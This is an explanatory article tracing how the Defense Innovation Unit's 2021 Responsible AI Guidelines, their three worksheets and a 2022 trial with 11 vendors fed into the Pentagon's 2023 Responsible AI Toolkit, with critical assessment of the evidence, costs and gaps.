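# How the Defense Innovation Unit's Responsible AI Guidelines fed into the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit

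## The Defense Innovation Unit's 2021 guidelines and worksheets

The Responsible AI Guidelines are a short manual, with three worksheets of questions, for people who plan, build and run artificial intelligence systems for the US military. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that prototypes and buys commercial technology, published them in November 2021. It wanted to turn five ethical principles, which the Department of Defense had adopted the year before, into steps that a program manager or a software company could take on a project. The department's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* lists the worksheets among the sources of the Responsible AI Toolkit, which the department made public in 2023.

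The Toolkit belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads AI policy and adoption across the department. CDAO did not exist when DIU wrote the worksheets, and its predecessor, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, coordinated ethics policy. By 2022, as Smith (2022) noted in *DoD Responsible AI (RAI) Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, CDAO led the work on "Responsible AI", the department's name for putting the principles into practice.

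### How DIU buys technology

DIU was founded in 2015, and its mission is to help defense organizations use commercial innovation, according to C4ISRNET's *Defense Innovation Unit publishes ethical AI guidelines* (2021). Jared Dunnmon, then technical director of its AI and machine learning portfolio, described the buying process in the Brookings Institution's webinar *Responsible AI from Principles to Practice* (2022). A military organization brings DIU a problem. DIU checks that a commercial market could address it, usually with something not quite ready to buy off the shelf, such as a young company's early product or a tool that a large firm built for its own use and never sold. DIU then posts a problem statement of about two pages, hears pitches, picks a company and negotiates an agreement, aiming to finish these steps within 90 days. The prototype project runs for one to two years. If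 the vendor meets the military partner's success criteria, DIU can write a memo that authorizes the department to buy the product at scale.

DIU awards its prototype contracts as other transaction agreements, which are largely exempt from the federal acquisition rules. Dunnmon told Federal News Network that DIU uses this structure to spread successful prototypes through the department. Because the standard clauses mostly do not apply, each agreement has to spell out any ethics obligations the vendor has to the government. DIU's prototype contracts make up a small fraction of military procurement, and the Guidelines apply only to them, as FedScoop pointed out in *DOD organizations plot implementation of ethical AI in new guidance*.

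### The five principles

The AI Ethical Principles came out of the Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the department, and the Secretary of Defense adopted them in February 2020. Heather Roff, their primary author, said at the Brookings event that a supporting paper of 70 to 80 pages spelled out what they meant in practice. In shortened form, following the U.S. Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, they are:

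- Responsible: personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and remain answerable for the AI they develop, deploy and use.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology and how its makers built it, with data sources, methods and documentation that an auditor can follow.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing covers its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it lives.
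- Governable: engineers build systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can disengage or switch off when they misbehave.

The wording sets goals without specifying how to meet them, including how much testing is enough, who checks the data, and who has the authority to switch a system off.

### From principles to questions

DIU's commercial partners ran into this almost at once. Dunnmon recalled that they welcomed the principles and then asked what, concretely, they had to do. In March 2020, a month after the adoption, DIU began an initiative to build the principles into its own prototyping and buying, according to its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*. DIU released the guidelines on November 15, 2021, after about 18 months of work and testing, as Vergun reported in *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'* for the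 department's news service. The main outside partner was Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a government-funded research center. Companies, academics, government officials and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center also gave advice.

Dunnmon led the effort, and his DIU colleague Bryce Goodman co-wrote the accompanying report, *Responsible AI Guidelines in Practice*. Carol Smith and Alexandrea Van Deusen took part for Carnegie Mellon, according to the Software Engineering Institute (2022).

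DIU tried the method on live projects while it was still writing the guidelines. Perez reported for the trade outlet MeriTalk that the projects covered predictive health, underwater autonomy, predictive maintenance and supply chain analysis. Two became case studies in the report. Quantifind's *New Guidelines Help Operationalize The Defense Department's "Ethical Principles for AI"* describes the report from a vendor's perspective. One case study was a healthcare project with Google, Jenoptik and Enlitic. The other, Countering Foreign Malign Influence, used Quantifind's software to map links between people and organizations from public and commercially available data, so that analysts could find networks they would struggle to spot by hand.

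The document's timing gave it more prominence than DIU's small budget share would suggest. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was supposed to give the deputy secretary department-wide guidance by mid-October 2021 but missed the deadline, and its chief of responsible AI left around the same time. FedScoop therefore called DIU's 33-page document the department's first detailed AI ethics guidance.

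### The three worksheets

Each worksheet covers one stage of a system's life: planning, development or deployment. The vendor, the military partner and DIU's program manager all have to address the questions. Dunnmon said DIU tried to make them understandable to junior and senior staff, and to people with and without technical training.

Planning comes before anyone builds anything. At this stage staff from the agency that wants the system work with the program manager to settle what it should do, what resources it needs and where it will operate, as Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024) explain in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*. In Dunnmon's account there are five questions, in this order:

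1. Have you clearly defined the task, a quantitative measure of performance, and a benchmark to compare the system with?
2. Have you evaluated who owns the candidate data, whether you can get access to it, where it came from and whether it is relevant?
3. Have you identified the end users, the other stakeholders and the responsible mission owner, meaning the person answerable for the operation that the system serves?
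4. Have you done harms modeling, that is, estimated how likely the system is to hurt someone and how badly?
5. Have you set out how to find errors, correct them and roll the system back?

The benchmark matters because the value of most AI systems depends on how well people already do the task. Dunnmon explained that a system that looks mediocre may help a great deal if people currently do the task terribly, but a system has to be very good to add anything if they already do it well. He told Federal News Network that a team without a clear answer on task, measure and benchmark cannot tell whether the rest of the effort is worthwhile.

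The development worksheet applies once engineers are building the system. Its questions cover how the team will prevent deliberate or accidental manipulation of data, how it will monitor and report on performance after release, who has the power to change the system and certify the changes, and whether a third party can audit it. The contractor does much of the explaining at this stage, according to *Ethics for an Automated Army*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Monitoring and auditing come up this early because both depend on records and access points that are much easier to build in than to add later.

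Planning and development are roughly linear, but deployment is a loop. The team keeps checking that the task and the data are still valid, keeps running functional tests, and repeats its harm assessment and quality control. Dunnmon explained that testers usually cannot cover every situation such a system will face. The surroundings may also change until the model's assumptions no longer hold. All of this work costs money. After looking at what upkeep would take, some partners told DIU they were not sure AI was worth it. Dunnmon said DIU replied that they might be right.

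### An X-ray system in the planning stage

In DIU's workshops, participants practice the planning worksheet on a pizza-delivery drone. The 2021 report uses a more serious example, a system for examining X-ray images. The worksheet's five questions can be applied to such a system, using the case study's real answer on harms and invented answers for the other four.

The task might be to flag images that show any condition on a list, so that a doctor reads those first. The measure could be the share of true cases the system catches at a fixed rate of false alarms, and the benchmark would be what radiologists achieve today, including how long patients wait. If radiologists already read every image within an hour, a system that saves ten minutes may not be worth maintaining.

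On data, the team would ask where the images come from, whether the hospital may share them, and whether the patients resemble those whom military doctors treat. Common conditions will dominate almost any such collection. If a rare condition appears in 10 of 10,000 images, a model can miss all ten and lose only a tenth of a percentage point of overall accuracy, so a team that checks only overall accuracy would not notice the failure.

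The users are radiologists, but the list of stakeholders has to include the patients, and a named medical official has to be responsible for the outcome. The next step is harms modeling. While working with the Guidelines, the actual team realized that its system could deny critical care to patients with certain rare conditions, so it tested the model on rare classes of X-ray images. For rollback, the team would need a way to detect a rise in missed cases and a plan for returning every image to the ordinary queue.

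This is the best evidence from 2021 that the questions changed a system's development, though DIU picked the case for its own report. The lessons from the Quantifind project are milder. Larger language models performed better but could also introduce bias and erratic behavior, and the team saw the need to keep measuring both each model and the whole system. Quantifind also said the Guidelines mirrored many of its existing practices; if so, they required little new from the company.

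### When an answer is not good enough

The questions form a flowchart, and a team is supposed to satisfy those in one stage before moving to the next. DIU published no score or pass mark. According to DIU's 2022 review, a vendor usually proves it has complied by getting DIU to accept its completed worksheet. A contract may require a company to comply, but no statute defines compliance. Dunnmon told FedScoop that DIU could write the guidance into the statement of work (the part of an agreement that sets out what the vendor must do) and into contractual milestones. Where DIU does so, a poor answer can hold up a milestone. Otherwise, DIU can do little more than persuade vendors and choose which ones to work with.

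Problems can remain after acceptance. DIU counts the process as successful if the team has identified and documented an issue, even without a solution. The most drastic response is to drop the system. According to the report, this is an acceptable result, since some proposed national security systems "may have no route to responsible deployment".

Blanchard and colleagues find this too loose. They argue that a question such as whether the task is clearly defined comes without criteria for clarity, and that nobody can confirm all the stakeholders are listed without a rule for who counts as one. They trace the weakness to DIU's model, responsible research and innovation, which prompts researchers to reflect on consequences but does not tell them what is permissible. They credit this approach with discouraging box-ticking, but consider it unacceptable in defense to leave ethical decisions to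 local staff who may lack the expertise.

The objection seems right about harms and stakeholders, where two teams could give very different answers and both pass. It is weaker against the requirement for a measure and a benchmark, since a reviewer can easily see whether a number is there.

### Reception in 2021

In the department's announcement, DIU's Dunnmon listed four aims for the guidelines: to speed programs up by clarifying goals, risks and trade-offs at the outset; raise confidence in how developers build and test AI systems; support changes in how the department evaluates and adopts them; and prompt conversations that projects need. In Emerj's *The DIU's Responsible AI Guidelines*, an article for business readers, Dunnmon and Smith presented almost the same list as things the work had already achieved. They gave no figures for time saved or harm avoided, so these claims are best read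 as the developers' own impression.

DIU was less consistent about how binding the Guidelines were. A spokesperson called them "highly prescriptive" in an email to VentureBeat, quoted in *Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021), and hoped the thinking would spread to private companies. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, contractors must follow them. Dunnmon more carefully described them as guidelines drawn from experience, not department policy, and at Brookings he called them DIU's "best working hypothesis", which would need constant feedback and revision. His description is more accurate, given how DIU contracts. Goodman claimed that nothing else in the US government was as detailed, and said the team had already shared the report with five civilian agencies, including the Department of Transportation and an ethics group at the Internal Revenue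 Service.

Critics noted that the Guidelines did not mention autonomous weapons, three years after thousands of Google employees had protested against the company's part in Project Maven, a military surveillance project. VentureBeat doubted the document would persuade people who think ethics guidance from the Pentagon is a contradiction in terms. DeepLearning.AI also noted the omission and supported a ban on such weapons. According to VentureBeat, Goodman replied that the Guidelines were never a cure-all. He said they offered no universally reliable fix for biased data or a badly chosen algorithm, and that some systems might be unacceptable even if they followed the Guidelines.

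That is a fair answer to the complaint about bias, but it barely addresses the one about weapons. A better defense would have been that a separate department directive, 3000.09, covers autonomy in weapon systems, and that a prototyping office has no power to rewrite it.

Commenting in a personal capacity two months after publication, Roff praised DIU for putting "more meat on that bone". Her reservations were more about the setting in which the guidelines would be used than about their text. She said that a risk assessment is only as good as its assumptions, and that the department lacked good data on how people perform and fail when they work with these systems. She also worried that DIU's mission to prototype quickly gave it an incentive to match a product to a problem and deploy it before anyone had thought about training, trust or how the product would fit with older equipment and with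 allies. Each purchase might make sense on its own, but the force as a whole could still end up worse at operating together.

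## What happened when 11 vendors used the worksheets in 2022

In 2022, 11 technology companies with active prototype projects at the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) tried the worksheets. DIU's own review of the year describes the results and is the most direct evidence of how the worksheets worked in real procurement. DIU's staff grouped their observations as legal, procurement, technical or operational, and followed each with a recommendation.

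DIU reported no comparison group of vendors working without the worksheets, and it published no project data. The review doesn't name the 11 companies, and most of its findings use words like "some" or "in many cases" instead of counts. It shows what kinds of problems came up, but not how often or whether any system ended up better.

Eleven vendors is a small number next to the 81 prototype contracts that the Defense Innovation Unit's *Annual Report FY 2022* (2023) lists for the fiscal year ending in September 2022. But only 41 of the roughly 360 contracts since 2016 came from the AI and machine learning portfolio, so the 11 may be a fair share of the companies that had any use for the worksheets. The report's AI chapter describes three projects, including GigEagle, which matches reservists with short assignments. Software that picks people for jobs obviously raises questions about bias,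 but the chapter does not mention the worksheets, so an outsider cannot tell whether anyone used them for GigEagle.

### What a vendor had to do

Some of the companies were unsure whether the Guidelines were legally binding and asked their lawyers, which led to what DIU considered unnecessary back-and-forth. The question was reasonable for a company new to government work that received a government form along with its contract. According to *DIU Issues Step-by-Step Guidelines for Defense Stakeholders to Responsibly Use AI* (2021), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, most of DIU's AI companies were new to federal business. Across all of DIU's portfolios, 39 percent of the companies that won awards had never worked with the department before.

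The worksheets were not binding unless a contract made them so. Even then, the vendor had to give DIU a form that satisfied its staff, but did not have to deliver a system free of the problems listed on the form.

Suppose a vendor finds that its model misses one target in ten in fog and writes this in the development worksheet. If DIU accepts the answer, the vendor has met its obligation under the Guidelines, even though the model hasn't improved. The military partner decides separately whether it wants the model.

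DIU's Jared Dunnmon had given a reasonable defense of this approach at the Brookings Institution in January 2022. He argued that a system that fails 10 percent of the time may be worth deploying if the alternative is worse, as long as the people deciding know about the failures. When something later goes wrong, the team can check whether its records anticipated that kind of failure. If they did, the team may only need to revise its estimate of how often the failure happens or how much harm it does; otherwise, it has to rethink the system. A written record of an unsolved problem is therefore useful only if someone monitors the system after deployment, and DIU's findings about monitoring were discouraging.

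DIU had also softened its language. It had described the Guidelines to VentureBeat as "highly prescriptive", but after a year of use it wanted vendors to hear that the process was "focused less on compliance" than on raising issues for discussion, and that they could admit weaknesses without legal or contractual penalty. This message is hard to reconcile with a contract that ties a milestone to the worksheet, because frank answers may lead to further questions and a delay that bland answers might avoid. DIU recommended incentives and safeguards for companies that disclose problems, but did not specify them.

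### Trade secrets and thin answers

One vendor did not want to explain how it was checking for unintended bias because it feared revealing commercially sensitive information about its algorithm. DIU promised to keep the answers confidential and to ask permission before sharing them, unless the law required disclosure. It also explained that it wanted a description of the metrics the company used in training and deployment, not the source code, which would not have answered the question. A company can, for example, describe how it compares error rates between groups of patients without sharing its code. According to DIU's review, these steps resolved all of the vendor's concerns.

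*Implementing Responsible AI* (2022), a George Mason University white paper on data licensing, explains that the Defense Department traditionally asks for enough technical data to let someone else build or maintain a product. To follow the AI Ethical Principles, the department also has to understand how a system arrives at its results, which can mean asking for source code, proprietary datasets or details of the software's architecture. Commercial AI firms normally sell standard licenses or subscriptions and rarely give this material to anyone. The paper recommends custom licenses that give the government the access it needs for this purpose and protect the rest of the firm's information.

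DIU's solution was quicker because it asked vendors for less, which was probably sensible for a prototype. But DIU could not use a vendor's own description of its metrics to confirm that the vendor had calculated them correctly or that the results would hold on other data, so an auditor would need more evidence.

Other vendors' first answers were sometimes too short for DIU to meaningfully assess whether the project complied. This gives some support to the complaint by Blanchard and colleagues that the questions come without criteria for a good answer, although DIU's staff did notice the thin answers and did not accept them automatically. DIU's remedy was for program managers to say at the outset how much detail they expect and, ideally, to supply examples.

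### Nobody to watch the system

The most serious finding was that once a system entered service, the department often had neither the people nor the tools to monitor the vendor's performance, and relied on the vendor to monitor itself. The military customers rarely set aside money for monitoring.

Dunnmon's account of the 2021 case study on mapping links between people and organizations shows why the work is demanding. The operational measure might be how many known cases of criminal behavior analysts find with the system, and how fast. The system probably relies on hundreds of separate machine learning models, such as one that judges from a sentence whether two people are married and another that judges whether one has invested in the other's company. It is hard to predict how an error in any of them will affect the analysts' search, and the data sources can become less accurate over time.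 A customer who sees only the finished map may not notice either problem.

Most vendors that had reached the deployment stage hesitated or delayed when DIU asked about their machine learning operations (MLOps), the tools and routines a company uses to update, release and monitor its models. They tended to share their MLOps plans only when DIU specifically required it. Many vendors had also put off adding tools that show how a model is behaving or why it gave a certain result, because these were complicated to fit into existing systems or because the vendors lacked the staff.

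As far as DIU knew, nobody in the defense enterprise had yet audited an AI system in service. A vendor could therefore answer the development worksheet's question about third-party audits correctly without its system ever being audited.

### What the worksheets cost

DIU's rough estimate was 2 to 6 hours per worksheet, varying considerably with the project's risk. Each project had three worksheets, one per stage, for a total of 6 to 18 hours. If all 11 vendors had completed all three, the total would have been 66 to 198 hours, or at most about five working weeks for one person. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, 18 hours would cost $3,600, or about 0.13 percent of the $2.8 million average for DIU's 41 AI awards.

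DIU called the demand on staff "considerable", even though these numbers are small and it had tried to keep the Guidelines light. Each project had a DIU program manager, a DIU technical expert and support from a dedicated Responsible AI team that included technical and ethics specialists. The vendor's engineers had to produce the documentation. DIU gave no hours for its own staff or for the meetings where they reviewed the answers.

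The estimate also seems to leave out the work needed to answer the questions. Testing a model on rare conditions, as the X-ray team did, takes much longer than writing down the result. A team has to revisit its deployment answers for as long as the system is in use.

DIU described its in-house experts as integral to the trial's success. An ordinary program office can download the worksheets but may have nobody who can judge the answers. DIU advised that every program under review needs access to a Responsible AI specialist, though not necessarily one of its own. Projects tended to go best when a technical expert took charge of the worksheets and called in outside help as needed, while the program manager coordinated.

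### Did better answers go with better work?

DIU reported that vendors with a solid grasp of Responsible AI requirements also performed better overall. It concluded that a company's Responsible AI strategy, or the lack of one, can be a valuable sign of its general technical competence.

This correlation is weak evidence. DIU did not say how it measured the companies' grasp of Responsible AI or their performance, or how strong the correlation was, and 11 companies is a small sample. Suppose six companies had a good grasp and five did not, and that four of the six performed well (67 percent) but only one of the five did (20 percent). Even if performance had nothing to do with grasp of Responsible AI, at least four of the five good performers would fall in the group of six about 18 percent of the time by chance.

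Another reason for caution is that DIU wrote the Guidelines, ran the trial and reported the correlation. Its staff may have rated a company's engineering more highly because they liked its worksheets, or the reverse. Even if they judged both accurately, the worksheets may not have improved the software, because a company with plenty of good engineers will probably fill in forms well and build good software anyway.

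DIU proposed to use a company's Responsible AI strategy as a signal when choosing among bidders. It did not claim that the worksheets had improved anyone's performance, and a strategy can be a useful signal without improving performance. But all 11 companies had already won their contracts, so the trial provided no information about the bidders DIU had turned down. Weaker bidders will also write a strategy once they know it earns them credit.

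DIU had a more objective measure available: whether a prototype led to a follow-on contract. In its annual report, DIU counted 17 such successes in fiscal 2022 and gave a cumulative rate of 47 percent. One of the 17 was Quantifind, the company from the 2021 case study, whose new agreement had a ceiling of $23.6 million over five years. Accrete, another firm that maps links in large collections of documents, had received an agreement with the same ceiling a week earlier. DIU did not publish which of the successful companies had used the worksheets. Follow-on contracts also depend on budgets and the customer's plans, but a comparison would have provided evidence other than staff impressions.

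### What DIU asked for next

Many of the recommendations were for the department as a whole, and DIU expected CDAO to take on several of them:

- Responsible AI work in the contract from the start. Requests for proposals should ask bidders for their strategy, and a good one should help them win. The statement of work should then include a plan with responsibilities, timelines and costs, so that vendors can price the effort. Dunnmon had mentioned statements of work as an option in 2021, and the fact that DIU was still recommending them suggests that the practice was not yet routine.
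- A light risk-screening tool. The projects in the trial carried very different risks, but DIU had no systematic way to decide how much expert attention each should get. The planning worksheet does contain a risk assessment, but by the time a team fills it in, the review has already begun.
- Guidance on outside standards. Several bodies, including the International Organization for Standardization and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, had published their own standards for responsible AI. The department had not said which of them fit its own guidance.
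- Technical standards for audits and for monitoring after deployment, along with training for the staff who would carry out the audits.
- Monitoring and explainability tools from a central office such as CDAO, at little or no cost to individual programs.

The contract proposal is the most practical of these because it deals with price and effort before either side commits. It would also add to an already slow negotiation. In fiscal 2022, DIU took an average of 142 days to award a prototype contract, against a goal of 90, and it said it needed more contracting staff.

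DIU was already working with the Navy to buy monitoring and explainability software, which it hoped to add to the Overmatch Software Armory, a Navy-wide service. The review does not name the purchase, but it was probably Project AMMO, which provides MLOps tools for underwater drones. According to Edwards, in *DIU, Navy Issue Success Memos to 5 Machine Learning Operations Toolset Providers*, five companies received prototype agreements in the fall of 2022. In an exercise a year later, their tools cut the time needed to update the drones' models by 97 percent. That figure does not measure how reliably anyone catches a bad model, but *Arize Ai — AMMO*, DIU's catalog entry for one of the five products, does list monitoring of both models and data.

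Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported a further Navy award to Domino Data Lab, another of the five, and ARY News' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* put a later contract at up to $99.7 million. These are large sums for the kind of tool DIU had in mind, but the Navy bought it for its own mine-hunting drones, whereas DIU had asked for a central supply that any program could use.

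## From the worksheets to the 2023 Responsible AI Toolkit

While the 11 vendors were trying out the worksheets, the department was making plans for all its AI projects. In June 2022 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which set out 64 "lines of effort", or tasks, for offices across the department. The Toolkit followed in November 2023 as one of its main products. CDAO kept nearly all the worksheets' subjects and added many more, but it dropped DIU's practice of having someone outside the project team accept or reject the answers.

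### The Pathway and the Working Council

The Pathway groups its tasks under six tenets, which Hicks had set in a memorandum of May 2021. Brooks, in *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI & The Responsible AI Toolkit*, a set of slides from August 2024, puts them briefly:

- Governance: modernize the structures for continuous oversight.
- Warfighter trust: earn justified confidence through training and testing.
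- Product and acquisition life cycle: find and reduce risks throughout a system's life.
- Requirements validation: make sure AI systems match operational needs.
- Ecosystem: promote a shared understanding at home and abroad.
- Workforce: build, train, equip and keep a workforce that is ready for Responsible AI.

The worksheets relate most directly to the third tenet. Diane Staheli said in a December 2022 CDAO interview, *RAI Chief Diane Staheli*, that her team was working on the acquisition tasks with Tradewind, a department program for buying AI faster.

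CDAO coordinated the 64 tasks, while teams in the military services and other parts of the department were responsible for them. CDAO also led the Responsible AI Working Council, whose job was to put the Pathway into practice. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) represented the under secretary for research and engineering on the council, where it concentrated on standard documentation, contact with industry, and ways to report and manage problems. Its seat gave it direct access to the people building the Toolkit, but it's unclear which parts of the Toolkit, if any, resulted from that access.

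### How the Toolkit works

The Toolkit is a web application with two main parts: a long series of questions, called the SHIELD assessment, and a database of tools to help a team answer them. CDAO's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?* divides the assessment into six activities, whose initials spell the name. Here they are for the X-ray system from DIU's 2021 case study, with invented answers:

1. *Set Foundations.* The team finds the laws, policies and ethical rules that apply and lists possible harms and opportunities. It might write: "The model may miss rare conditions and delay care for those patients."
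2. *Hone Operationalizations.* It turns that worry into something measurable, such as the share of rare cases the model misses compared with radiologists.
3. *Improve & Innovate.* It tries to reduce the misses, perhaps by collecting more images of rare conditions, and looks for improvements beyond the minimum.
4. *Evaluate Progress.* It tests whether the misses have fallen far enough.
5. *Log for Traceability.* It checks that the records are in order and shares the lessons with other projects.
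6. *Detect via Continuous Monitoring.* It watches for a decline in performance once doctors rely on the system.

The sentence about rare conditions is a Statement of Concern, a note of one or two sentences on a risk or an opportunity. According to CDAO's *SHIELD Ideation*, the team gives each statement an estimated likelihood and impact, a priority and options for mitigation, then tracks it to the end of the project. One of CDAO's *examples of statements of concern* deals with the accidental disclosure of sensitive personal data. CDAO suggests measuring the danger with software that monitors the risk of re-identification. The remedies include encryption and limits on storing data on personal devices.

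CDAO recommends that a team settle the questions labeled "Gate" before it moves to the next stage. A shorter "LITE" version of the Toolkit consists of the most critical items, built around the Gates. A project may have to decide for itself what passing a Gate means, for example how many missed cases are too many. CDAO reasons that the project's own staff know the field best. That is sensible for a threshold like this, but it also lets a team choose a standard it already meets. Blanchard and colleagues had objected that DIU's questions lacked criteria for a good answer, and the same objection applies here.

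Every question also has role tags showing who does the work, who is accountable for it, who supports it, and whom the team should consult or inform. An engineer can filter the list to the items that need an engineer. CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* says this means program managers no longer need to know everything about a program or chase down experts for answers. That fits DIU's experience in its trial, but the tags only help if there are experts to fill the roles, and CDAO acknowledges that on a small team one person may hold several of them.

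The database holds more than 70 tools, most of them free, open-source software for tasks such as detecting bias. One group estimates when a model's input differs too much from its training data for its output to be trustworthy. CDAO's *RAI Tools List* describes the entries as illustrations. CDAO does not endorse them, plans to replace many of them with the department's own tools, and reminds staff that they still need the normal approvals before installing anything.

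### Putting numbers on risk

CDAO's *Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR)* is the part of the Toolkit for finding and scoring risks. It sorts risks into six groups: social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability. The team places each risk in one of four bands of probability, from "very unlikely" (up to about 20 percent) to "very likely" (above about 80 percent), and rates its consequence as minor, modest, major or extreme. It then reads a score from a grid.

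In CDAO's example, a likely risk with an extreme consequence scores 12. A mitigation then makes the event very unlikely, and the score drops to 4. Both scores fit a formula that multiplies likelihood by consequence, each rated from 1 to 4.

The team adds up the scores in each group, and the decision maker sets the acceptable limits. CDAO gives an example with three conditions: every single risk scores below 6, no risk of harm to people or the environment remains, and each group totals less than 30. A project that misses its limits should go to a higher level for a decision. If one AI system depends on another, some of the risk carries over. For example, if the first system has a social total of 7 and the team puts the strength of the dependency at 30 percent, the team adds 2.1 points to the second system's social total.

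This arithmetic looks more exact than it is. A 20 percent chance of an extreme outcome scores 4 and passes the first of the three conditions (though not the second, if the outcome is harm to people). Adding up scores also penalizes thorough teams, because a team that splits one broad risk into three specific ones will usually get a higher total. CDAO says that DAGR's questions are not go/no-go criteria, and it would be a mistake to use the scores that way.

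### The worksheets and the Toolkit side by side

CDAO's SHIELD questions follow seven stages, from intake to use, and several of these stages address subjects in the worksheets. *SHIELD Intake* deals with purpose and people, *SHIELD Assessment* with data and measurement, *SHIELD Development/Acquisition* with vendors and budgets, and *SHIELD Integration & Deployment* with operational testing and incidents.

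| Subject | DIU's worksheets, 2021 | CDAO's Toolkit, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Task, measure and benchmark, all in the first question | Use case at intake; measures, baselines and suitability of AI at the third stage |
| Data | Ownership, access, origin, relevance | The same subjects, plus labeling, outdated data and undersampled groups |
| People | End users, stakeholders, mission owner | A stakeholder map and a senior owner for ethical, legal and safety risks |
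| Harm | How likely and how bad | The same, plus indirect effects, use for other purposes and effects on allies |
| Errors | Finding them, correcting them, rolling back | Expected failures, rollback or stoppage, incident reports |
| Audit | Whether a third party can audit the system | Access for auditors in the purchase requirements, and a budget for routine audits |
| After release | Repeated checks of task, data, function and harm | Continuous monitoring, retraining and updated documents |
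| Who judges the answers | DIU, when it accepts a worksheet | The project itself |

The Toolkit is much longer than DIU's worksheets. Its three stages before development contain 59 numbered items, many with several parts, while DIU's planning worksheet has five questions. At an assumed 15 minutes each, the 59 items would take almost 15 hours, compared with DIU's estimate of 2 to 6 hours for a worksheet. Some items would take far longer, such as a risk assessment that extends to society, the environment and political structures. *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024), a presentation by the Toolkit's chief architect and a naval intelligence officer, nevertheless includes "lightweight" among the design principles. The role filters shorten each person's list but don't reduce the number of questions the project as a whole has to answer.

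DIU also put the benchmark earlier, in its first question. In the Toolkit, a team checks feasibility at intake, but it reaches the questions about baselines, and about whether AI can do anything that a simpler tool could not, only after it has mapped its stakeholders and assessed its risks. The team may therefore complete a good deal of paperwork on a project that ought to be stopped.

Some of the additions are valuable, particularly for buyers. CDAO asks whether the supplier and the department have agreed who is accountable if a purchased system goes wrong. It also asks whether the requirements avoid locking the department into one vendor, and lists 11 activities that both sides should have budgeted for, including monitoring, retraining, user training and retirement of the system. The deployment items cover whistleblower protection and a way for people harmed by the system to seek a remedy.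 In its 2022 review, DIU also pressed for budgeting and monitoring, but did not mention vendor lock-in, whistleblowers or remedies for people harmed.

The biggest loss in the move from the worksheets to the Toolkit is an outside reader for a team's answers. When vendors in the 2022 trial sent in answers too thin to assess, DIU's staff noticed. A team that gives thin answers in the Toolkit can carry on unless its own managers object. The vendor's role is also less clear. DIU addressed its questions to the vendor, the military partner and the program manager together. Johnson and Hanna's list of roles has no separate entry for a vendor, whose engineers presumably count as the "AI Development Team".

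### How much came from DIU

CDAO credits DIU in the executive summary, which lists the Guidelines and worksheets first among the works on which CDAO built the Toolkit. The other two are the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in early 2023, and IEEE 7000, an engineering standard for addressing ethical concerns during design. Johnson and Hanna use the phrase "building upon and incorporating" for all three.

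The same presentation gives DIU a smaller role in the method. CDAO worked top down, by reading the AI Ethical Principles closely and asking what kind of tool each phrase would require, and bottom up, by surveying existing tools, frameworks and standards. The Guidelines were one of several examples in that survey.

CDAO credits whole documents but names no source for the individual SHIELD questions at the intake, ideation, assessment, acquisition or deployment stages, so readers cannot confidently trace a particular question to a worksheet. NIST's influence is easier to see. One item concerns policies for "mapping, measuring, and managing" risks, which are three of the four functions in NIST's framework. DAGR explicitly adopts NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI.

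The best textual evidence of DIU's influence is slight. Under one intake item, teams are to involve stakeholders "throughout the planning, development, and deployment stages", which are the worksheets' three stages rather than the Toolkit's seven, but these words are common in software projects. CDAO took the Toolkit's life cycle from a diagram in the Pathway, not from DIU. Harms modeling, rollback and monitoring are common ideas in the field, and DIU itself had drawn on practices from industry, universities and nonprofits. The worksheets were certainly an input, but most of the overlap in the table would probably exist even if CDAO had worked from NIST's framework alone.

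### What became of DIU's requests

CDAO partly addressed most of DIU's 2022 recommendations. For example, DIU wanted vendors to plan and price Responsible AI work in the statement of work. The Toolkit's budget question covers this in more detail than DIU's advice did, but a program manager still has to turn it into contract terms.

CDAO intended to help with that. In the executive summary, it promised "an acquisition toolkit with standardized contract language" in the near future. In February 2024 Johnson and Hanna still listed an acquisition version of the Toolkit as future work, and Brooks did the same six months later. In 2025 Johnson, in *Operationalizing AI Assurance*, listed "AI Acquisition Resources" as an area of work but didn't describe a finished product. There is no public sign that CDAO released the promised contract language. This is probably the most important missing piece,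 because only a contract could make the worksheets binding on a vendor.

DIU also asked for a quick screening tool to decide how much expert attention each project needs. DAGR doesn't meet that request because it is a detailed assessment that a team carries out once a project is under way. A team with a low-risk project therefore has to do much of the assessment before anyone can establish that the risk is low. The LITE version reduces the work but doesn't adjust it to the project's risk.

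CDAO did more to meet DIU's request for guidance on outside standards. By building on NIST's framework and IEEE 7000, it showed which standards it took seriously, and Johnson's 2025 slides list a mapping between the Toolkit and several of them. But DIU had wanted guidance on whether a vendor's work under one standard would count under another, and these steps don't provide it.

CDAO tells teams to establish auditing procedures for the whole system, its components and its users, whereas DIU had asked for technical standards specifying what an auditor should check. DIU's request for centrally funded monitoring and explainability tools initially led to the list of unendorsed open-source software. That software has no license fee, but a program still needs someone to get it approved, install it and read the results.

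### A voluntary process

The U.S. Department of Defense called the Toolkit "a voluntary process" at its launch, and CDAO states that the Toolkit has no legal or policy authority of its own. The worksheets were no more binding by themselves, but DIU could write them into its own agreements. CDAO offered the Toolkit to every AI project in the department, most of which it did not run or pay for, so it had a far larger potential audience than DIU but less leverage over each project.

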